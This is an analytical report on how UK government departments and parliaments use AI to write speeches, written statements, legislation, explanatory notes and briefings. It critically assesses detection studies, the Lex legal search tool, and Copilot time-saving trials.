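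The government enforces the standard, which is policy and not law, through budgets. A team that wants money for a tool within the standard's scope must first commit to publishing a record, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament. This works for a new system with its own budget, but not when an official uses a chatbot that the department bought years ago for something else.

A wider scope would not solve the problem, because each record describes a tool and not each use of it. Even a perfect entry for Copilot would not show which acts contain text it generated.

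### Speeches and questions

Without records, people can only look for signs of AI in the text. They first tried this on speeches, where AI was used early and, at first, openly. LBC reported that in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the Conservative MP Luke Evans read the Commons a speech about the past year in the style of Churchill, and told members that ChatGPT had written it.

Few have been so open since. PoliticsHome searched the official record of both Houses for "I rise to speak", the phrase Tugendhat had treated as a giveaway. Members had used it 601 times so far in 2025, compared with 131 times in the first eight months of 2024 and 227 in the same period of 2023. Parliament did not sit for several weeks around the 2024 general election, so 2023 is the fairer comparison, and the phrase was still more than two and a half times as common in 2025 as it was then. Chatbots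 are a plausible cause, but the election also brought in more than 300 new MPs, who may use stock openings more than experienced members do. The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* reported that Tugendhat had aimed his complaint at the Labour benches, where most of the new MPs sat.

Mike Reader, a Labour MP, defended the practice to PoliticsHome. He receives more than 500 emails a week and thinks he needs AI to deal with them. He also said many MPs use tools like ChatGPT every day for letters and speeches.

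MPs may also be using AI to draft written questions. According to The Spectator Australia, Commons clerks blamed AI for a rise in the number of these questions, which cost £150 to £240 each to answer. The clerks now have an AI feature that lists earlier questions at least 80% similar to a new one, and staff then decide whether the new one breaks the rule against repetition. Some MPs called this a ploy to avoid scrutiny. UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026) shows that when one of them asked how accurate the feature was, Nick Smith replied that staff found it helpful but gave no figure. The feature detects repetition, which doesn't show whether an MP used AI. Hayes sent the same sentence to one department after another because MPs have to ask each department separately, as they did long before chatbots existed.

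### The study of parliamentary texts

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a program to distinguish human from LLM writing and ran it on thousands of texts from the British and Swedish parliaments.

The study calls all of these texts "motions", as did most of the publicity. The Swedish texts are motions, but the British ones are written statements from Hansard, Parliament's official record. Ministers use these statements to announce decisions and report on meetings, and civil servants normally draft them. The British half of the study is therefore more relevant to government writing, and less relevant to backbenchers, than the study's title suggests.

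The researchers collected 5,266 statements from 2014 to 2020, when they could safely assume that people had written everything. They picked 200 from each year and had one of Google's Gemini models summarise each one. Gemini then wrote new statements from half of the summaries, and an OpenAI model did the same with the other half. This gave the researchers 1,400 human statements and 1,400 artificial ones on the same subjects. They split all the statements into paragraphs and dropped the very short ones.

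The program works by adding up weights. Every word and two-word phrase that occurs often enough gets a weight, and the score of a passage is

s = α + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where f is how often a word or phrase occurs in the passage, w is its weight and α is a constant. Each weight starts at (c₁ − c₀)/(c₁ + c₀), where c₁ is the number of times the phrase occurs in the LLM texts and c₀ the number in the human ones. A phrase that the LLMs used 30 times and people used 10 times would start at 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. If the score is zero or more, the program labels the passage as LLM text, and the further the score is from zero, the more confident it is.

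This method lets anyone see why the program flagged a passage. The LLMs tended to write "United Kingdom", for instance, where officials tended to write "UK". But no single word decides the result. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK" in one artificial paragraph lowered its score from 13.6 to 8.8, and swapping several other words as well lowered it to 2.94, still on the LLM side. When the researchers asked Gemini to make the paragraph sound more human, however, some versions scored slightly below zero and passed as human.

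The program correctly classified 95% of paragraphs it had not seen before, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human-written ones as AI-written. To reduce such errors, the researchers ignored any paragraph with a score between −5 and 5 when analysing the 4,209 statements from January 2021 to April 2026. They also scored each statement as a whole.

| Year | Whole statement flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
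|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% |
| 2026 (to 29 April) | 2.12% | 15.45% |

The headline finding is that the share of statements flagged rose from 3.5% in 2022 to 15% in 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so people wrote nearly all of that year's statements before it was available. Most of the 3.5% must therefore be false alarms, unless almost all the flagged statements date from December. The 2.35% flagged in 2021 are almost certainly all false alarms. The difference between 2021 and 2022 is about nine statements and could easily be chance.

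Edinburgh Napier University's press release, *Calls for greater transparency* (2026), hides this problem. Its table starts in 2022 and presents the 3.5% as texts with "some AI content". Above the table, the release mentions only one false positive from 2021, which is correct for whole statements, but the table is about paragraphs. The release also reports that 243 texts contained AI-assisted content. The yearly percentages match that total only if 2021 is included, so about 18 of the 243 come from a year when ministers' offices had no chatbots.

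Even allowing for false alarms, LLM use very probably increased. If about 3% of statements would be flagged by mistake, then about one in eight in early 2026 had at least one paragraph that an LLM wrote or heavily edited. Results for whole statements also suggest an increase, although the 2026 figure is based on about seven documents. Some of the rise could instead come from the change of government in July 2024, because the program learned human style from statements by Conservative ministers and their coalition partners, and Labour has different subjects and favourite phrases. Officials who read a lot of chatbot prose may also start to write like it. Neither explains very well why the rate nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026.

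Suvanto and colleagues also searched the statements for any admission that AI had helped, using words such as "ChatGPT" and "Copilot". They found none.

### Could a detector find the passage in the act?

Someone could train a similar detector on old acts and run it on new ones, but acts are long and the reported passage may be a single line. If a detector wrongly flagged 3.5% of human passages, it would flag about seven sections in a 200-section act written entirely by people. If an LLM had written one of the 200 and the detector flagged that one too, there would be about eight flagged sections, and nobody could tell from the scores alone which one the LLM wrote.

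The 3.5% figure is only illustrative. It is the share of whole statements in the study with at least one flagged paragraph. The average statement has about 12 paragraphs, so the error rate per paragraph was much lower, probably under 1%. But because the act is unnamed, a searcher would have to check every act since late 2022, and even an error rate of 0.5% would produce about 50 false alarms in 10,000 sections.

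The study's detector may also be less reliable on older acts, because it was trained on text from 2025 and 2026 models. The researchers acknowledge that earlier models might have given different results. The detector could therefore miss a line that an official pasted from a chatbot in 2023 or 2024, and would very likely miss one that a drafter had then edited, as a competent drafter would. Someone would also have to check the drafting file for every section it flagged to find out who wrote it.

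## Lex, explanatory notes and the work of parliamentary drafters

i.AI built Lex for people who work on legislation, but it does not draft clauses. It is mainly a search engine for the statute book. The prototype could also draft explanatory notes for government bills, according to UKAuthority's *i.Ai develops Lex tool for legislative drafting*. i.AI developed it with the Ministry of Justice, the Government Legal Department and the National Archives, and consulted the OPC about what drafters needed.

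### How Lex finds a law

Statutes often use technical terms instead of everyday words. *Parlex and Lex*, a January 2025 entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory of civic software, gives the example of a question about flying drones near airports. Many of the rules are in the Air Navigation Order 2016, which refers to "unmanned aircraft" and "aerodromes", so a search for the exact words of the question could miss them. Officials have usually relied on colleagues who knew where to look.

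To make the law searchable by meaning, i.AI first split it into sections. A section usually deals with one point and is the unit that lawyers cite. A model then turned each section into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Developers train such models to give similar numbers to passages with similar meanings, even if the passages share no words.

When someone asks a question, the system makes an embedding of the question too and looks for the sections with the nearest embeddings. DSIT describes this step in its official record for Parlex, the sister tool that searches parliamentary debates. A common way to measure nearness is to multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results:

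similarity = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + q₃s₃ + …

The q numbers represent the question and the s numbers represent a section, both scaled so that a perfect match scores 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (0.8, 0.6) and the section on unmanned aircraft is (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A section on fishing licences at (0.6, −0.8) would score 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the system would return only the unmanned aircraft section. Lex combines this with other search methods, which helps when the user already knows the statutory term.

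Finally, an LLM summarises the sections that the search returned, with citations. A citation only shows where a statement is supposed to come from, so the reader still has to check that the cited section supports it.

A section with a high score is probably about the right subject, but it may not answer the question. A section that bans something can have a similar embedding to one that permits it. The search may also return a section without the definition that determines who it covers, which could be 40 sections later. In *UK Legal Research with Lex API*, a set of instructions for LLMs that use Lex, i.AI warns that some results score well only because their titles match, and tells the model to read a provision before citing it.

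In early 2025, Lex users typed questions into i.AI's own interface, Lexplorer, and an LLM chose among nine tools to research the answer. i.AI now describes Lex as a "data layer" that people connect to a model of their choice, such as Copilot or Claude. Lex supplies the text of the law and the user's model writes the summary. Two officials could therefore get quite different summaries of the same sections, so no single accuracy figure could apply to Lex.

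### The index and the state of the tool

i.AI's page *Building better government* puts the index at 1.5 million sections of legislation and 63,000 court cases. Its description of the published code, *Lex*, counts 220,000 acts and statutory instruments, 892,000 amendments and 89,000 explanatory notes, in a total of more than 8.4 million documents. That total must count parts of documents separately. Coverage is complete only from 1963, and i.AI used AI to transcribe the older laws from PDFs, so anyone relying on old wording should check the original.

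The description of the code also lists 70,000 judgments, but i.AI had disabled them while it waited for a licence from the National Archives. Without them, a user could find a section of an Act but miss the case in which a court interpreted it.

By mid-2026 i.AI had opened Lex to the public and classed it as "Live", the last phase in the government's scheme for digital services. But i.AI still called Lex experimental in its description of the code, and told developers not to build working services that depend on it. Few officials seem to have been using Lex when Brecknell wrote about it in January 2026. She quoted i.AI's warning that "legal knowledge and expertise is likely to be needed" to understand the results. This makes Lex less useful for the policy officials who would gain most from it, because someone without legal training would struggle to notice that a relevant act is missing.

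It is unclear whether i.AI kept Lex's function for drafting explanatory notes. Burges Salmon, a law firm, listed it among the features i.AI announced at the start, and Brecknell also mentioned it. i.AI's page from mid-2026 describes only search, summaries and analysis, but the description is short and may simply omit the function. Anyone with access to a bill could still connect an LLM to Lex and ask it to draft explanatory notes, since the model could look up the act that the bill amends.

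### What a note has to get right

Notes on amendments are the hardest to write, because an amending clause often makes no sense without the act it changes. Take an invented Food Stalls Act 2011, in which section 12 reads:

> (1) A person must not sell hot food from a stall without a licence.
>
> (2) Subsection (1) does not apply to a person who sells hot food from a stall on fewer than 28 days in a calendar year.

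A new bill contains this clause:

> 4. In section 12(2) of the Food Stalls Act 2011, for "28" substitute "14".

Whoever writes the note has to apply the clause to section 12 and work out whose position changes. A correct note could be:

> Clause 4 narrows the exemption for people who sell hot food only occasionally. At present, a person who sells hot food on fewer than 28 days in a calendar year does not need a licence. The clause lowers that threshold to 14 days, so a person who sells on 14 to 27 days in a year will need one.

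A fluent but wrong note could be:

> Clause 4 reduces the licensing threshold for hot food stalls from 28 days to 14, easing the burden on small traders.

The clause adds to the burden on small traders, so the wrong note misstates its effect, even though its subject and numbers are right and it sounds like a real note. A person or a model that saw only clause 4 might well guess that a smaller number meant a lighter rule. An MP who trusted the note could vote for the opposite of what they wanted, and a trader could break the law by selling food on 20 days without a licence.

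Smaller mistakes would be harder to spot. A note with the phrase "between 14 and 28 days" would be wrong by a day, because someone who trades on exactly 28 days already needs a licence. A note might also add that the change applies "from 1 January" when the bill lets a minister set the date.

The hardest mistake to catch involves a law that neither the clause nor section 12 mentions. Suppose a Festivals Act 2019 said that section 12(1) does not apply to stalls at registered festivals. Lawyers call this a disapplication. It does not change the wording of section 12, so someone could read the whole Food Stalls Act without learning of it. A note saying that everyone who trades on 14 days or more will need a licence would then be false. i.AI tells models to look for disapplications separately, because a search for amendments to one section can miss them. It gives the real example of the Victims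 and Prisoners Act 2024, which disapplied section 3 of the Human Rights Act in some contexts.

A good current model given section 12 would probably get the direction of the change right. It would have more trouble with the festivals, because it would have to search for a law that nobody had mentioned.

*From Law to Gherkin* (2025) found similar errors when versions of Claude and Llama turned food-safety regulations into Gherkin, a structured form of plain English that programmers use to specify how software should behave. Ten participants made 120 assessments and rated the results highly for clarity and completeness, but also noted omitted clauses and invented details in their comments. Output can therefore get a high average rating and still contain the kind of error that matters most in law.

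*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. Part of the task was to write a judgment. GPT-4.1's style was nearly indistinguishable from a professional's, and at first even the jury thought the judgments looked valid. But every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, although the models could search earlier cases and the human candidates could not. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date. The jury's first impression is still relevant because later models write at least as smoothly.

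### The trials in New Zealand and Australia

In 2025 New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office tested whether an LLM could write a usable first draft of an explanatory note. The test was one of five AI projects that the office ran with five companies over six months. In New Zealand the people who draft a bill also write its notes, whereas in Britain the sponsoring department writes them.

The office limited the test to amendment bills. Apolitical, a website for public servants, describes the design in a case study that it wrote with help from AI. Ordinary software, not the LLM, split the bill into parts and matched them to the existing act, which was possible because New Zealand already stores its legislation in a structured form that computers can read. The LLM then summarised what each clause would change, and a drafter could ask for another version or edit the text.

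The technology company Catalyst built the prototype. It tried models ranging in size from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, then further trained one of the smallest on 200 examples of New Zealand legislation. It ran the system on servers in New Zealand so that unpublished bills would not be sent to a foreign AI company.

According to Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*, notes on whole bills still needed a lot of human work. Clearer instructions helped with simple amendments but not enough with long, complex bills. Giving the model one clause at a time made the drafts usable. In the food stalls example, the model would get clause 4 together with section 12, which it needs to get the direction right. It still wouldn't get the Festivals Act unless somebody had designed the software to look for disapplications.

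Larger models wrote better notes but cost more to run, and their mistakes were harder to catch. Catalyst worried that drafters would trust them too much, so it let users compare several versions of a note, which would make them choose one instead of just approving it. This probably helps when the versions disagree, but if they all contain the same mistake, comparing them could make a drafter more confident in it.

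It is much less certain how well the notes met drafters' standards. Catalyst concluded that staff could review and refine them efficiently, but it was the supplier, and it does not say how many notes drafters accepted or how many errors they found. It also says the method works for any type of legislation, although the trial covered only amendment bills. Nobody measured whether the tool saved time. Andy Neale, the office's deputy chief executive for digital services, suggested that halving the time it takes to write a note would count as a success, but that was a hope for the future.

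The office published a report and released the code for others to use. It left four questions for a later phase: which size of model to use, how good a draft has to be, where the tool would fit into the office's work, and how drafters should help write the model's instructions. The trial shows that a small model could produce drafts worth further study. It is weak evidence about what the best models of late 2026 could do, since the office chose small models partly because of cost and security.

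Australia's federal drafting office discloses less about its trials. Its *AI Transparency Statement*, last reviewed on 20 May 2026, lists using AI for routine administration, non-sensitive internal messages, analysing information, and summarising, searching or improving "internal work products". It does not mention drafting bills, but an unpublished bill could count as an internal work product, and the office also lists "policy and legal" among the areas where it uses or may use AI. The statement gives no results and doesn't separate current uses from possible ones, so readers can't tell whether the office's drafters have ever used AI to reword a clause.

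### Whether a model could draft the law itself

De Mounteney was positive about tools like Lex when she spoke to Brecknell, but said that LLMs "can't do the analysis required to interrogate policy proposals". She therefore thought they could not yet draft laws on complex ideas. She had been in touch with many of her counterparts across the Commonwealth, and said they were all finding the same limit.

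Civil Service World published the interview on 26 January 2026, but she probably gave it in 2025. The article says the Steel Industry Act passed "in April" and Humphrey launched "earlier this year", and both happened in 2025. Her remark is therefore evidence about that year's models. She also said "at the moment", which suggests she expected them to improve, and they have since improved a great deal.

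Most later statements come from other people. In May 2026, Thomas-Symonds told Parliament that officials mostly use AI to check drafts, which is consistent with de Mounteney's view. A model may be good at checking whether clause 4 refers to the right subsection, which is a question about the draft, but poor at judging whether the minister really wants to license school fairs, which is a question about policy.

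In August 2026 Michelle Daley, the new president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, said that at least two of the association's conferences had discussed help from AI. Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) reported that AI might relieve a chronic shortage of drafters, but with significant drawbacks, especially in the Caribbean, where many laws are not readily available online. A tool like Lex would have little to search there. Lawyers for the US Congress were more negative that month, complaining that AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write (Stan, 2026).

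Few researchers have tested the question directly. In late 2025, *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of AI* (Bar Siman Tov, 2025) described AI in legislatures as still underexplored. The most relevant recent experiment is in *Can AI agents make law?*, for which Ricaud and Galushko (2026) asked LLMs to write constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. They chose this subject because no existing law covers it, so the models could not simply copy an answer.

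In each session, one LLM played six or seven characters, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and sometimes a would-be tyrant called the Hegemon. The characters debated and voted on proposals. Forty sessions with six families of models produced 40 constitutions containing 627 clauses. Ricaud and Galushko used embeddings, which Lex also uses, to measure how far each clause was from human constitutions and from existing law on digital rights.

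They judged that all the clauses made legal sense. Most combined a familiar legal idea with the vocabulary of AI. The privacy of the home, for example, became a private area of memory to which only the AI held the keys. The models were much worse at working out how the new situation would differ. Several constitutions included rules on agents that modify themselves, but treated this as if it were human learning and did not pursue the subject further. A person who learns something remains the same person in law, but an agent that rewrites itself may not be the same agent in any useful sense, so a drafter would have to ask whether its old promises still bind it.

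They also left out rules about humans unless instructed to include them. This is a serious weakness in a drafter, since much of the job is noticing what is missing from the instructions.

The experiment still differs from the OPC's work in important ways. A constitution mostly states general principles, while a bill usually has to fit into a large body of existing law. The models also had no department to question, as OPC drafters do. The six model families did not include Anthropic's, and OpenAI's only entry was GPT-OSS, which it releases for others to run, so the results may understate what the best models could do. Ricaud and Galushko concluded that AI can help people to make law but still depends on their legal reasoning, a view close to de Mounteney's.

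A better test could use Law Commission reports, which explain a policy in detail and often include a draft bill by parliamentary counsel. Researchers could give a model the report without the bill, ask it to draft one, and then have experienced drafters compare the two bills without knowing which was which. They could also plant a contradiction in the policy and see whether the model pointed it out or worked around it. The reports would need to be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model could reproduce the real bill from that data. No one appears to have published a test like this with current models.

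Rabanos and Spaić (2026) argue in *The Death of the Legal Author* that an LLM's text can be law, and that judges can interpret it, even though an LLM has no intentions. They observe that legal philosophers often treat law as the expression of an author's intention. In practice, royal assent makes a bill law in Britain whoever or whatever wrote it, so the passage that the New Statesman reported is as binding as the rest of its act.

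### Saving time and losing thought

Simon Case, the former cabinet secretary, saw no problem with AI writing laws. He asked Dunn why anyone would "resist a technology" that could "save vast amounts of time". Dunn argued the opposite, citing Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, who told him "Writing is thinking. Reading is thinking." She said that people write laws to affect the world far into the future, and should choose the words with the greatest care.

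Case is right that time matters. Officials sometimes have days to produce a bill, and tired drafters also make mistakes. His argument is weaker if most of the time goes into deciding what the law should do, as de Mounteney's account of the work suggests. A model that writes a clause in ten seconds saves little time if the department needs three weeks to decide whom the clause should cover.

It could even make matters worse. If difficulty in drafting is often a sign of confused policy, as de Mounteney believes, a model that drafts anything easily removes a useful warning. Suppose the minister in the food stalls example wants everyone who trades regularly to have a licence, but has also promised that school fairs will never need one. A drafter might discover that some schools sell hot food every Saturday, and ask the department which aim should give way. An LLM might instead exempt any stall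 that is "incidental to a community event". That seems to satisfy both aims, but councils and courts would then have to decide, instead of the minister, whether the Saturday stalls need a licence.

Bender's argument is too broad if it applies to every word of a bill. Drafters have always reused wording from earlier acts. The provision that gives an act its short title and a list of places where "the 2011 Act" has to become "the 2026 Act" both take little thought. Automating some of this would be reasonable, provided someone checks the result. Case could also reply that fast drafts help people to think. A department that saw three versions of an exemption on the first day might notice the problem with school fairs sooner.

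Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026) presents an attempt by Mauro Zamboni, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, to separate gathering, organising and comparing knowledge from legislative judgment, which he ties to democratic authority. The distinction fits Lex well, since searching the statute book is plainly the first kind of work, but it fits drafting badly because the wording of an exemption can look like a technical matter and turn out to be the main political decision in the bill.

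Using AI to check a finished draft avoids much of the problem, because a person has already had to think through the text. In Estonia, a member of the public used AI to build a tool that looks for mistakes in legislation. It found an error that let online casinos avoid tax, which cost the state about €2 million a month. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reported that the prime minister, Kristen Michal, then encouraged parliament to consider using AI to avoid such errors.

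Writing explanatory notes can also be a check on a bill. Someone who has to explain clause 4 in plain language may realise that it applies to people the minister meant to exclude. If a model writes the note, that person may never go through the reasoning. But a drafter could also use the model's note to test the clause. If the note misstates the clause, other readers may misunderstand it too, and the drafter can reword it before the bill is published. This works only if the drafter knows what the clause should do and reads the note closely, so it may not save much time.

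### How new drafters learn

De Mounteney's other concern was training. Drafters develop their judgement over many years, and most parliamentary counsel stay in the OPC for their whole careers. She told Brecknell that an office that automates much of its junior work has to find another way for people to learn. She expected about ten of her colleagues, roughly a fifth of the office, to retire in the next seven to nine years.

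With fewer experienced drafters, the OPC will want tools that make the rest faster, but it will also need people who can recognise a bad clause when a model produces one. Drafters learn to do this partly by writing bad clauses themselves and having a senior colleague explain what was wrong. A junior who only edits a model's drafts will have fewer mistakes of their own to learn from. The loss of skill would take years to appear, because the experienced drafters would go on catching errors until they retired.

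An office could reduce the risk by having juniors draft a clause before seeing a model's version, then defend the differences to a senior drafter. That would keep much of the training but lose some of the time saved. The departmental lawyers who draft most statutory instruments face the same problem as the OPC, and Parliament is less likely to catch their mistakes.

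## Chatbots for briefings, emails and policy papers

Few civil servants draft legislation, but nearly all write emails, and many write the briefings and submissions that ministers rely on to make decisions. Chatbots are used much more widely for this kind of writing than for drafting law. The evidence on this use is also better, because several departments have tested chatbots with their own staff and published the results.

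### The tools

i.AI built Redbox, and named it after the red cases in which ministers receive their papers. Officials uploaded documents and asked the chatbot to summarise them or write something from them. At a civil service festival in 2024, i.AI gave it a paper on problems with the National Grid and had it summarise ideas for solving them from a report by Ofgem, the energy regulator. Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, which describes the demonstration, put the number of users at more than 1,000. By February 2025 there were about 2,000.

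Copilot seems to have replaced some use of Redbox since then. DSIT, one of Redbox's main users, mentioned only Copilot in its answer to Hayes in April 2026. It gave Copilot just as an example, so some staff may still have had both.

Copilot comes in two versions. The free version is a chatbot that answers questions and writes text. The paid version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, also works inside Word, Outlook and Teams and can search the user's emails and files. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave all its staff the free version in April 2025, according to its report *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The trials described below all tested the paid version.

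Some departments also have their own chatbot. Rigby told Hayes, in the answer that Parallel Parliament republished, that Treasury officials use HMT-GPT and Copilot to help produce "policy drafts". Staff at the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) use Copilot and a tool called DBT Assist for tasks such as initial drafts, summaries and research, according to Dearden (2026) in *Department for Business and Trade*. Neither minister said how many of the papers sent to ministers start out this way.

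### From a folder of documents to a draft briefing

Suppose the minister in charge of the invented Food Stalls Act is about to meet an association of street traders, and an official has to write a two-page briefing. The official gives a chatbot an impact assessment, a long letter from the association and the notes of an earlier meeting, then asks it for the association's main objections and a suggested reply to each.

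If the documents are short, the tool can include their full text in the prompt. If they are long, it first picks out the passages closest in meaning to the request, much as Lex does with sections of the statute book. The tool then combines these passages, the official's request and some standing instructions into one prompt, and the LLM writes the briefing as a continuation of it. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The facts should come from the passages, while the layout and tone come mostly from the model's training.

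Microsoft 365 Copilot works in a similar way, but the official does not have to choose the documents because the tool can search everything the official has permission to open. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) warned that this could bring up files the user should never have been given access to. Most organisations in the trial kept Copilot's internet search switched off, so it answered from internal documents and what the model had learned in training.

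A draft can go wrong even if all the documents are good. The folder might hold an early impact assessment with an estimate of 3,000 affected traders and a final one with an estimate of 1,900, and the search might return the early one. The association might say on the last page of its letter that it accepts licensing and objects only to the fee. If the search misses that page, the minister will arrive prepared to defend licensing instead of the fee. If none of the documents gives the fee, the model may make one up.

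An official who looks for the source of the invented fee will not find one. The old estimate is harder to catch because it has a real source, and a citation to it would be correct. Officials also need to know which file a statement came from. Some who tried Copilot's "agents" (versions set up to work from particular files) in late 2024 found this difficult when the source was a shared folder, because the agents did not reliably identify the exact documents behind an answer. Microsoft has updated Copilot many times since.

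When a model drafts a submission, the draft can assume an answer to a policy question, such as whether school fairs should need a licence, without showing that there was a choice to make. The Institute for Government warned that an official who doesn't question such a draft could give a minister advice based on political priorities that the minister does not share. Checking the draft's facts would not reveal the problem, because they could all be correct.

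The institute also expected ministers' own use of these tools to change how they work with officials. A minister who can ask a chatbot about a new subject may be better at challenging officials, but may also become attached to a superficial point that officials then have to argue against. The institute still thought the benefits were too large to ignore. It wanted officials to concentrate on what a model can't find in documents, such as how hospital staff get round the existing rules.

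### The trial with 20,000 civil servants

From 30 September to 31 December 2024, GDS ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 20,000 staff from 12 organisations, including DWP, the Home Office and the Welsh Government. Towards the end it sent them a survey, and 7,115 replied. GDS asked how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with ranges from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour. It took the midpoint of each range, counted the top range as 60 minutes and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day. About 17% of users had noticed no clear saving, while more than a third estimated that they saved over half an hour.

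GDS worked out that 26 minutes a day would come to 13 days over a full year. The result fits a year of about 225 working days of seven and a half hours each:

26 minutes × 225 = 97.5 hours, and 97.5 ÷ 7.5 = 13 days

Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* put the estimated saving of 13 working days in its headline. That is more than two and a half working weeks, so the headline understates the estimate, presumably because it counts seven days to a week.

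Microsoft's other figure, by contrast, is too high. It equated the total saving to 1,130 people working for a full year, which matches 20,000 people each saving 13 days, assuming a 230-day working year. But nearly two-thirds of the 20,000 did not answer the survey, and in any month about a fifth of those with a licence did not use Copilot. If everyone who failed to reply had saved nothing, the average would fall to about nine minutes a day. That is too pessimistic, since some of them certainly used it, but people who find a tool useless are also less likely to fill in a survey about it.

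Even the people who replied could not really know how much time they had saved, because they had to guess how long each task would have taken without Copilot. GDS had no comparison group of similar staff without Copilot. Users also had a reason to give generous estimates, because they knew they would lose their licences when the trial ended and 82% did not want to go back to working without it. The government still told MPs and peers that the trial had used a "robust methodology", in a written statement published by UK Parliament (2025).

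Self-reports are much better evidence about things people observe directly, such as which tasks they use Copilot for and whether they like it. About a third of respondents used it every day in Teams, and a similar share did so in Outlook. In Word, weekly use was more common. Respondents reported saving the most time on drafting documents, at 24 minutes, and saving nine minutes on scheduling meetings. These figures are also guesses, but the ranking is more believable than the exact minutes.

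The Government Digital Service acknowledged that it could not find out from the survey how people spent the time saved, though many said they had moved on to more strategic work. The survey also asked only the people using Copilot. If an official writes a briefing in half the time but makes it twice as long, the survey counts the official's saving but not the extra time the private secretary spends reading it.

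### The evaluations by two departments

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) and the Department for Work and Pensions both took part in the Government Digital Service trial and also ran their own evaluations. DBT's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences, of which about 70% went to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. In November 2024 the department asked these users to keep a diary for a week. It received 300 usable diaries, which recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot.

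For each use, people noted how long the task had taken and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. Unlike GDS, the department then counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person did not use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. For example, an official who expects a paper to take three hours and finishes it in one has saved two hours, but if the official throws Copilot's draft away, the hour counts as a loss.

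In January 2026, DWP published its evaluation, which compared 1,716 people who had Copilot with 2,535 who did not. The department asked both groups how much time they spent each day on eight routine tasks, then adjusted for differences in grade, job, age and other characteristics. This design is better because nobody has to imagine how long a task would have taken without Copilot, although the answers are still people's own estimates.

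| Task | Department for Business and Trade: hours saved each time | The same after corrections | Department for Work and Pensions: minutes saved a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 | 20 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Searching for information | 1.1 | 0.7 | 26 |
| Summarising or transcribing meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 | 9 |
| Analysing data | 2.0 | 0.6 | 15 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 25 |
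| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 | 19 |

DBT's staff thought Copilot saved them two hours each time they analysed data, but correcting for work that they threw away or would not otherwise have done reduced the saving to 0.6 hours. The corrections barely reduced the saving for drafting. The two departments' results differ most on scheduling, where DBT found that Copilot wasted time, though it had only 14 examples.

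DBT also checked some of the diary results by watching 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst marked the work without knowing who had used Copilot. Only five people did the task of comparing two reports and writing a summary. Those with Copilot took under 13 minutes on average, while those without it took nearly 42. The Copilot summaries were also more accurate, scoring 4 out of 5 against 2.5.

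The other tasks went less well. Copilot saved 13 seconds per email, though the emails were somewhat better. With Copilot, people made a PowerPoint slide in about 11 minutes instead of 18 or 19, but those slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while slides made without it scored 5. Copilot users were also slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. In a survey about time alone, the inaccurate slides would have looked like a success.

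Microsoft's usage records give another reason to doubt the claimed saving of 26 minutes a day. At DBT, the average licence holder performed 72 actions with Copilot over the 63 working days of the pilot, little more than one a day. To save that much time, they would have had to save about 23 minutes with each action. Copilot could do that by summarising a long report well, but not by helping with an email.

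DWP's headline saving of 19 minutes a day appears to be the average for each kind of task, not the total for a day. The savings for the eight tasks, which also include 17 minutes for checking one's own writing, add up to 155 minutes, and 155 divided by eight is 19.4. The daily total would then be more than two and a half hours, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. Either way, the 19 minutes should not be compared with the 26 minutes from the GDS trial.

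The estimate also depends heavily on one adjustment. The difference between the groups was 10 minutes before any adjustment, and it stayed between 10 and 12 when the Department for Work and Pensions allowed for people's grade, job, age, gender and health. It jumped to 19 when the department allowed for their interest in AI. The department explained that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide part of Copilot's effect. That is possible, but users had already had Copilot for months when the department asked how interested in AI they had been before the trial, and a good experience with it may have changed how they remembered their earlier interest.

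DWP's evidence on quality consists of users' opinions, because nobody there assessed the work itself. About 73% of users agreed that Copilot had improved their work, and 85% rated the accuracy of its meeting notes as good or very good. Some were less happy, including one who had to check so many of Copilot's results for relevance that doing the job by hand would have been better.

The trial did not include frontline staff. According to DWP, Jobcentre staff had no access to Copilot during it, but Microsoft's announcement quoted a DWP work coach, someone who advises jobseekers, as having been "involved in the trial". Neither account explains the discrepancy.

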